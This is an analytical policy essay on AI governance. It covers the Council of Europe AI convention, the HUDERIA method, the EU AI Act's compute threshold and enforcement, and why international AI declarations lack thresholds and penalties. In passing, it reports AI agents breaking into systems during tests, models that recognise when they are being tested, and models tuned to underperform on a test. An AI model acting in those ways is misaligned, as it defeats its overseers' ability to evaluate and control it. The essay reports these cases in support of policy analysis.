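The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its text uses "shall" where the summit declarations use "recognise" or "plan to" (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 16, each party shall adopt or keep measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

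These measures must reflect how severe and how likely an impact is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Parties must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Article 16 does not specify which tests to run, what result would be unacceptable, or what should happen after such a result. For adverse impacts, parties need only adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that the impacts are "adequately addressed".

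The article's last paragraph comes closest to a red line. Each party must assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party decides which uses are incompatible and how to respond. A government that assesses whether to ban, say, face recognition in public places and decides against it has therefore complied with this paragraph.

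The drafters wanted a "uniform approach" to risk, which is hard to combine with their assumption that each government is best placed to make regulatory choices for its own country. Governments may sort AI systems into risk categories themselves or leave the assessment to the organisations that build and use them.

Some of the duties on remedies and procedural safeguards apply only to AI systems that "significantly" affect human rights. The explanatory report calls this a threshold requirement, though in a weaker sense of the term, and leaves each party to decide which systems meet it. Suppose a welfare office's AI system delays payments to 2% of applicants by three weeks. One government could call the effect significant because the applicants are poor, and another could call it minor because they eventually get their money.

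The treaty also covers only part of frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If tests in a closed laboratory showed that an unreleased model could design pathogens, the treaty would probably not cover that model. It might cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network during a test, because the test could then affect people's rights.

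### The options for private companies

Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private organisations that act on their behalf. For other private activity, which includes most frontier development, a party can either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare which option it has chosen, and it may change the declaration at any time.

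The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures but does not specify them.

The second option still carries a legal duty, because a party's measures must conform with the treaty's object and purpose. But the treaty does not settle whether a voluntary code for companies would meet that duty. A government could argue that it would, and other parties might find it hard to prove otherwise.

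### Follow-up by a Conference of the Parties

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done about public and private uses of AI. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, and it can hold public hearings. The Council of Europe provides a secretariat, which the AI summits lack, so someone will notice if a report is missing.

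Each party must also have an independent domestic body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. That body can enforce only the rules its own country has adopted, which may be weak even if the regulator is strong.

If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, with the Conference's help if they want it, but they do not have to go to court. The treaty gives the Conference no power to inspect an AI developer, fine a government or order a model off the market. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

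On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the convention scores high on obligation, low on precision and fairly low on delegation, since the Conference can recommend but not decide. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer had the same three grades, and two years later governments added the much more precise Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a later protocol could set thresholds. Governments could also amend the convention, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

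### HUDERIA, the accompanying assessment method

The Council of Europe has developed guidance for assessing AI risks, called HUDERIA. It has four elements, which the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* summarises:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The assessors look at the system's purpose, design and setting, list the people it might harm, and decide how much further work it needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** They consult people whom the system may affect.
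3. **Risk and impact assessment.** They examine each possible harm in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to prevent or reduce the harms and, where appropriate, how victims can obtain a remedy.

Assessors judge each harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (mainly how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability. They may combine these into a score, use a matrix or rely on qualitative judgment. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the authorities or the team responsible for the system make that choice. A threshold-based approach is one of several options.

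Two teams could follow HUDERIA carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same system. In an invented example, a system recommends which families child-protection officers should visit. It reviews 4,000 families a year and wrongly flags 120 of them (3%). One team scores each of the four variables from 1 to 4, adds the scores, and rejects any system that reaches 12. This system gets 13, so the team abandons it. The other team discusses the same facts and concludes that the protection the system would give children justifies the false alarms, provided that an experienced officer checks each recommendation.

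HUDERIA is not legally binding, even for countries that join the treaty. Its drafters also specified that it is not an aid to interpreting the treaty, which makes it harder for a critic to argue that a government has broken Article 16 by ignoring HUDERIA. It is still useful as a starting list of questions for a public body that has never assessed an AI system. But it was designed to examine a system in a particular setting, so it is less suited to a general-purpose model that millions of people use in different ways.

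### Signed by many, ratified by one

The treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

Five signatories must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

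More than two years after the signing ceremony, the treaty therefore binds no government to its rules on risk management. This fits Lipson's point that treaties are slow. The United States signed before the Trump administration took office, and that administration has since rejected global governance of AI, so the country seems unlikely to ratify soon.

### The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

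The AI Act is more precise. It applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A developer can contest the presumption by presenting evidence that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. The Commission, the EU's executive, can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities, number of users and other criteria. It can revise the threshold as the technology changes.

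Providers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The AI Act therefore has a threshold with a defined response, but that response is mainly more work for the developer. Crossing 10^25 operations does not make a model illegal, and the developer does not need a licence to release it. Somebody still has to set a second threshold, based on what the model can do, to decide whether it is too dangerous to release.

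### How the Code of Practice leaves capability thresholds to companies

Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain how developers can meet their duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers four main kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These include both categories of severe risk identified in Seoul.

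Under this chapter, a developer writes a safety framework with measurable tiers for each risk, normally defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer also sets acceptance criteria for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough, with a safety margin for error. It may continue to develop or release the model only if the risk meets those criteria.

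For hacking, an invented framework might have these tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known flaws in small programs | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | Take over one of ten simulated hospital networks | Release with monitoring and identity checks |
| 3 | Take over three or more | No release until added safeguards pass an outside test |

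Another developer could set the third tier at seven networks. Neither the Act nor the code specifies the right number, so companies still largely set the capability thresholds, as they do under the Seoul commitments.

The code makes an important improvement on the Seoul commitments, which give no regulator the power to demand an explanation of a developer's tiers. Under the code, developers have to justify their tiers and criteria and send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. If a developer sets the third tier at seven networks because its new model can already take over six, the Office can ask why and challenge the assessment.

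Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

### From notification to a possible fine

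Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €4 billion plans a model with 330 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It will train the model on 10 trillion tokens. For most language models, developers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to learn from it. Here the result is 6 × 3.3 × 10^11 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^25. The model will cross the threshold roughly halfway through training, but the company can calculate this beforehand.

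1. **Notification.** The company approves the plan on 1 March. It now knows that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, so it has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission.
2. **Possible objection.** It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In this example it does not try.
3. **Assessment.** The company follows the code. It finds that the model can take over two of the ten hospital networks, which puts it in the second tier, and plans a release with monitoring.
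4. **Questions.** The AI Office doubts the result because the company allowed its model only one attempt at each network. It raises the matter in a technical dialogue and then sends a formal request for information.
5. **Independent test.** The Office asks for access to the model and has experts test it with ten attempts per network. The model now takes over five.
6. **Corrective measures.** The Commission requires stronger safeguards. If they are not enough, it can restrict the model's availability or have the company withdraw it from the EU market.
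7. **Fine.** The company ignores the Commission and keeps selling the model. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of €4 billion is €120 million, so that is the limit.
8. **Court.** The company can challenge the fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The company's offence is failing to comply with its duties, and the number 2 × 10^25 matters only because it makes those duties apply. Steps 4 to 6 are the hard part, because the Commission has to show that the company's assessment or safeguards were inadequate. If the company had given its model ten attempts but placed the third tier at seven networks, the two sides would be arguing about how much risk is acceptable, which the Act doesn't quantify.

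The maximum fine also depends on the company's turnover. For a firm with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the limit would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For the largest developers, losing access to the European market could cost far more than the fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogue as the "first tool of choice". If dialogue is not enough, the Office can use the formal powers in the example above. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same limits on fines as that example.

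In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule.

The AI Office used these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They followed break-ins by AI agents over the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had reported to the EU under the Act.

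In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew wider attention to the inquiry into those incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. Timing is probably one difficulty, because the Act largely excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least some of the trouble arose during testing. The Commission can reply that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks from the development stage onwards. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act will have a gap similar to the one in the September leaders' call for testing before deployment.

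By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or withdrawn any model under these powers. This is unsurprising after four months, but it makes the Act's effect on dangerous models hard to judge.

Staffing is another constraint. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for enforcement. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That seems a sensible use of a small staff, though it makes it more important to identify those models well.

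### The dispute over computing power

Critics object that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, using an efficient method and a lot of material on hacking. Another removes the most dangerous material from its training data, then trains a general model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The first model could be better at hacking, but only the second exceeds the EU threshold.

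Scholefield and colleagues explain that researchers also disagree about whether the total should cover only the computing power used for initial training, or include later improvements and the computing power a model uses when it answers questions. This matters because a model can often do better on a hard problem if it has longer to reason. Two copies of the same model could pose different risks if one gets a minute for each task and the other a day.

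The main reply is that developers can calculate computing power before training ends, when they have no finished model to test, so a threshold set in computing operations gives the regulator time. If the law required a company to prepare only after a dangerous test result, the company might already have a model worth stealing and no adequate security.

The alternatives have problems too. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that nobody has an objective, standard measure of the amount and quality of training data, and that a model's design is hard to express as a number. The campaign group PauseAI would add expected capabilities to the threshold but acknowledges that these are hard to predict. The number of parameters is easy to count, but it tends to rise with computing power anyway and is harder for outsiders to monitor.

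The critics are right that a threshold of 10^25 operations does not measure danger. This matters less for the AI Act than it would for a ban, because the EU uses the threshold mainly to decide which developers must assess their models. A developer above the threshold can present evidence that its model is safe, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Designation is the weaker correction because the Commission must first find the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

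How much a compute threshold's imprecision matters depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Under a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could develop them above 2.5 × 10^25. The company in the example would be at about 200 times the first limit and just under the second. Under the AI Act, it can develop the model on its own if it meets its obligations. If the Act instead banned development above 10^25 operations, the poor match between computing power and danger would be a much stronger reason to reject the threshold.

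### A legislature, a regulator and a court

The two instruments score differently on the six parts of a complete pledge:

| Part of the pledge | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Systemic risk; the code names four main kinds |
| Choose the test | Each party | Developers, though the AI Office can run its own |
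| Fix the threshold | None; each party decides | 10^25 operations for the legal duties; developers set capability tiers |
| State the response | Each party | Assessment and mitigation; no release if the risk is unacceptable by the developer's criteria |
| Check compliance | National oversight bodies; reports to the Conference | The AI Office |
| Impose a consequence | Depends on national law | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market |

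The difference comes largely from institutions that predate concern about frontier AI. Through earlier treaties, the EU's member states had already given powers to a legislature, a regulator (the Commission) and courts whose judgments bind companies and governments. The legislature consists of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. The Council does not need unanimity to pass a law like this one, so a single government could not have vetoed the threshold. The state laws on frontier AI in California and New York also rely on existing legislatures, officials and courts.

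The governments that endorsed the summit declarations cannot outvote a reluctant participant, and they have no shared office that can demand a company's test results or court that can decide what "appropriate" means. The EU endorsed the main texts from Bletchley to New Delhi, but its regulator has no authority over what companies offer only outside Europe.

The EU has some influence abroad because foreign developers want to sell there, but using that influence can provoke their governments. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission can expect a similar reaction if it fines an American AI developer or orders its model off the market.

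## Why thresholds and enforcement are left out: the explanations tested against the cases

Fear of how a powerful government might react is one possible reason for avoiding thresholds and penalties, and there are several others. The texts described so far allow a rough test of each:

| Text | Who signed | Firmness | Tests | Threshold | Response | Checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
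| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | "Encourage", "as appropriate" | None specified | Optional risk categories | Each state decides | Voluntary openness by developers | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | "Plan to", "recognize" | Criteria for judging risk | A plan to identify them | "Appropriate" safeguards | Governments promote outside evaluations | None |
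| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Promises | Each company chooses | Each company sets its own | No development or release if risks stay too high | Companies report publicly | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | Each party decides | None | Each party decides | National bodies; reports to a conference | Depends on national law |
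| EU AI Act and code, 2024–25 | EU law for 27 member states | Binding law, voluntary code | Developers choose; regulator can test | 10^25 operations; developers set capability tiers | Assess and reduce risks | AI Office | Fines, withdrawal from the market |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 countries, two organisations | "Note" | None | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, two organisations | "Take note of" | Voluntary collection of tools | None | None | None | None |
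| Call for Control, 2026 | 21 countries, European Commission | "Call for" | Unspecified tests before deployment | Capability thresholds, no level | States meet | A possible future institution | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Voluntary | Company and auditor choose | Internal minimum standards | Internal team deals with risks | Auditor and board committee | None |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | From "commit" to "recognize" | A shared framework, still to come | None | Shutdown mechanisms with no trigger | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | None |

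Developers have set all the published capability levels, and no group of governments has agreed on one. Because many of the same governments signed these texts, comparing them can't prove why thresholds and enforcement are missing, though it can show where an explanation fails.

### Immature tests

Governments may have avoided thresholds because nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities well enough to set them. If two competent institutes can test the same model and get scores nine points apart, a minister who accepts a limit of 80 doesn't know how strict that limit is.

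If measurement were the main obstacle, governments would set thresholds where measurement is easy. The EU did so by choosing computing power and leaving the capability levels to developers. The summit governments could have used the same measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists an American executive order, the EU AI Act, a draft Chinese law and the work of the British testing institute as all using computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny. President Trump has since revoked the order, but it was in force when ministers met in Seoul. Without a better test, the ministers could still have agreed to tell one another about every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was already the American reporting level.

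Immature tests also can't explain why governments left out commitments that require no measurement. The Seoul ministers could have named an institute to draft their proposals, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration could have set a deadline for reporting incidents. The timing also counts against this explanation, because the summit texts became less specific between 2024 and 2026 while the institutes learned a great deal about testing. Part of the institutes' work did become harder over that period, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

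The state of the science is a good reason to avoid an exact capability score, but it doesn't justify having nobody work on one.

### The cost to countries with leading developers

A limit on frontier models falls hardest on the countries where companies build them, and a government may refuse to accept that burden if a rival does not. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies paused for a year and Chinese companies kept going at the same pace, the Americans would end up five months behind.

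Politicians in both countries have used this argument. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lawmakers in each seem to have backed away from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other. Technology lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. In the Chinese debate, the corresponding argument was that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

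If rivalry is the obstacle, the texts that both countries sign should be the weakest, and they roughly are. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which contain no threshold, and neither signed the Call for Control, which mentions one. The EU, which has few leading developers, passed the strictest law.

Some cases do not fit the rivalry explanation. The United States signed the Seoul plan to identify thresholds, and its position later changed with its government, although its industry's interests stayed the same. California has a binding law even though most of the leading American developers are based there. When nine governments met in Paris in November 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, yet it still left out thresholds. Some of the nine had their own companies to consider, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, both of which signed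 the declaration. Rivalry therefore explains the absence of the United States and China better than it explains the modest promises of the governments that did sign.

### Many signatories, few obligations

Governments may also have to choose between a text that many countries sign and one that requires a lot of them. The best-known argument for this view is in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), a reply to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even without much enforcement. The paper compares these states to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it switched to easier music. States may likewise keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little change. Downs and colleagues call the amount of change a treaty requires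 its "depth".

In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% can survive if a country that cheats loses the benefits of cooperation for two periods. As cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but in general a deeper agreement needs a stronger punishment.

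The history of trade policy fits the model. Under the old world trade agreement, members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Arms control fits less clearly. The SALT II treaty would have allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%, but the later START treaty cut warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that START looks deeper than it was because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

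As expected, the content on dangerous models almost disappeared from the summit texts after Seoul, as the number of countries rose from 27 to 58 and then to 90. But Bletchley had only one more country than Seoul, and its text was much vaguer. The small group that signed the Paris Declaration didn't agree on a threshold either. The EU's 27 members did, but they didn't need unanimity. A small group may make agreement easier, but it clearly isn't enough to produce a threshold.

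A later paper, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004), argues that the trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. For example, if eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, the sixth-strictest country's preference wins, but if only the five strictest join, the third-strictest country's does. When each country can accept a different limit, as in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adding a reluctant member need not weaken anyone else's promise.

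A shared AI threshold is a single policy of this kind, so lenient governments would tend to push it upwards. Governments could still respond differently when a model crosses it. One country might require a licence and another an outside audit, while all of them notify each other.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global environmental treaties to see which features went with more or fewer ratifications:

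| Feature of the treaty | Difference in the number of ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Financial or technical help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | About 7.5 times as many |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

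The secretariat result surprised Bernauer and colleagues, who suggest that ambitious treaties are more likely to have a secretariat. They also caution that the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have deterred nobody because they were too weak to matter. Even so, the results suggest that governments could add some checking to an AI declaration without losing many signatories, and could offset the deterrent effect of a numerical threshold by offering help. The Paris and New Delhi summits offered poorer countries access to computing power and training, and the organisers could have combined that offer with a threshold.

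Timing may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large membership leads to shallow terms in a founding trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements. If AI declarations work the same way, a broad and vague first text would not necessarily prevent a more demanding second one. So far, however, the summits' declarations have become less demanding.

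### Uncertainty about where danger begins

Cooperating to avoid danger is hard when nobody knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a game with 400 students in Germany, who did not know it was related to climate change.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1 for a common pot, and each chip in the pot paid €0.05 to every member. If the pot held fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Beforehand, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

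When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten reached it. A fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and protected €15, so it paid to contribute as long as the others did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, and all ten groups reached 150 when they knew only that they could lose between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. On average, the students proposed a group total of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77.

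The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a group is about to reach 200 chips, which would make it completely safe. The last expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Since the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, that chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point, a benefit to the buyer of only €0.15. Each student therefore does better by holding back. If the range were only ten chips wide, the same chip would lower the risk by ten points and be worth €1.50. The widest range at which buying still pays is

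€15 ÷ €0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

To test this dividing line, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with 100 students for each:

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
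| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The results change sharply where the theory predicts, between a range of ten chips and a range of twenty. (The figures for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those sessions.)

Later work found a weaker effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, so players could see and react to what others did. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold and a 42% chance when they did not. In one version, the organisers narrowed the range of possible thresholds halfway through to between $108 and $132. The chance rose to 61%,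 but with only ten groups this could have been luck. Most groups stopped near $120, the middle of the range, though another $2 from each player would have made them safe.

These experiments apply only partly to AI. The players were certain that a threshold existed, whereas governments disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Every player also had the same resources, while in AI a handful of companies matter far more than everyone else. The players' contributions added up, but one reckless AI developer could undo the restraint of the rest. There is also a reward for getting ahead in AI, which would make cooperation even harder.

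The experiments also concern a danger point set by nature, whereas governments choose the threshold in a declaration and can do so without knowing where the real danger lies. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they set a limit of 2°C on global warming despite wide scientific uncertainty, then pledged cuts too small to meet it. Uncertainty about the danger does not explain why the AI declarations have no number, but it helps to explain why governments promise so little and deliver less. The unfulfilled Seoul plan fits that pattern.

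Even a rough threshold may be worth having. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly to get stronger cooperation. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined.

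### Compliance that nobody can see

States might refuse to limit AI because they couldn't tell whether others were cheating. Baker and colleagues studied how to check rules on very large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of specialised chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that a country's declared projects are what it says they are, and also that it has no undeclared ones. That includes projects in known data centres and in hidden ones. The study identifies six methods:

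| Method | How it works | How soon states could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Soon, with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Soon, with little preparation |
| Intelligence work | Agencies gather evidence through informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |
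| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared | After more research and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for all the computing that took place | After more research and testing |
| Security features in chips | The chips keep records of their own activity | After more research; some chips may need replacing |

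The methods that rely on people are ready first, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A violation involving only a few loyal staff might never be discovered. The technical methods could eventually provide much better evidence, but for now a state could probably evade them.

Most of the items missing from the declarations would be easy to check, so poor visibility is probably not the main reason governments leave them out. Anyone can see whether a government has published a threshold or sent a report on time, and the European Commission can check models sold in Europe without needing special chips. The Paris Declaration gives the visibility explanation a little support, since governments firmly committed to whistleblower channels, which outsiders can easily check. But verification is mainly a problem for agreements that limit what rivals may train in secret,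 and none of the declarations sets such limits.

Seeing a violation doesn't guarantee a reaction either. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set exact limits on warship size. It capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

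### Ministers without the necessary powers

One explanation is that ministers promise little because they have little control over the release of AI models. A minister at a summit may have no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, and may not even know that the model exists. Belfield points out that until recently governments learned of new models when companies announced them, unless a company chose to give notice earlier.

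The two Seoul texts support this explanation. Companies can withhold their own models, and they promised to do so if the risks stayed too high. Ministers, who mostly had no such power, said they would look for thresholds. The British institute still needs developers' consent to test a model before release. Ministers also need their parliaments' support for treaties. Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties and found that countries were less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority or when a treaty was legally demanding.

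But some governments with the necessary powers have not used them to promise more. When China and the EU endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, China already required security assessments for many public AI services, and the EU already had a numerical threshold in law. The texts contain neither. A government that lacks a power can also ask its legislature for it. Belfield outlines how it could do so in stages, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs, later submitting risk assessments, and eventually needing a regulator's approval to release a model. A declaration could commit its signatories to begin this process at home by a certain date, which any government has the power to attempt.

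### The case for leaving pledges loose

There are real arguments for leaving thresholds out. A government that sets a number early may choose the wrong one, and even a good one will go out of date. Developers will also adapt to it. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not that serves its purpose. For example, a company could train a model just below a computing limit, or tune it to do badly on one particular test.

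The EU partly solved the problem of outdated numbers by letting the Commission change them, and the American executive order gave the same power to the secretary of commerce. Declarations have no equivalent official, so an exact number in one might stay unchanged until the next summit. That is a serious objection to writing numbers into a declaration, but governments could still ask a standing body to set and revise them.

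Loose pledges can also build institutions. Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits with prompting companies to take safety more seriously and strengthening the position of their internal safety teams. They also say that regular meetings helped turn early discussions into firmer commitments. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* offers theoretical support, with a model in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones. In this model, a group of cooperating countries can also start small and grow. But members of a shallow agreement in the model still do part of what is needed, whereas a government that only "takes note" of a voluntary charter may do nothing.

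The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised would also defend a cooperative approach. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, for example, think that states rarely break agreements on purpose, and that persuasion, technical help and openness work better than punishment. But they list ambiguous wording as one of the main causes of non-compliance, so even people who see little need for enforcement have a reason to want clearer pledges.

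The AI pledges led to the scientific report, the Network and twelve company frameworks, but the governments' plan to identify thresholds produced nothing public. This fits the orchestra comparison, because the pledges that succeeded required little sacrifice from those who made them. A government gives up far less by publishing a report on risk than by agreeing to restrict one of its own companies.

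Laboratory evidence suggests that a pledge can work without being legally binding. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were always free to break their pledges, but nearly all kept them when doing so was in their own interest. Governments that want to keep a declaration non-binding could therefore concentrate on making compliance worthwhile.

The case for loose wording was strongest in 2023, when hardly any of the institutions existed. There is now a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and a UN panel, but governments have not asked any of them to draft a threshold.

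### Interim thresholds, red lines and conditional treaties

Proposals for a next step differ in how much they would ask of governments:

| Proposal | Where the line is | What happens when a model crosses it | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim qualitative thresholds | A description of a dangerous capability | Closer study, notification or a meeting | Testers may disagree about whether a model qualifies |
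| Red lines | A capability too dangerous to allow with any safeguards | Nobody may develop or release the model | Leading countries must accept a ban |
| A conditional treaty | An amount of computing power | Auditors examine the developer and can have it paused | Governments must give institutes that authority |
| A cap with exit terms | A maximum amount of computing power for training | Nobody may exceed it until governments relax it | Rivals must be able to check one another |

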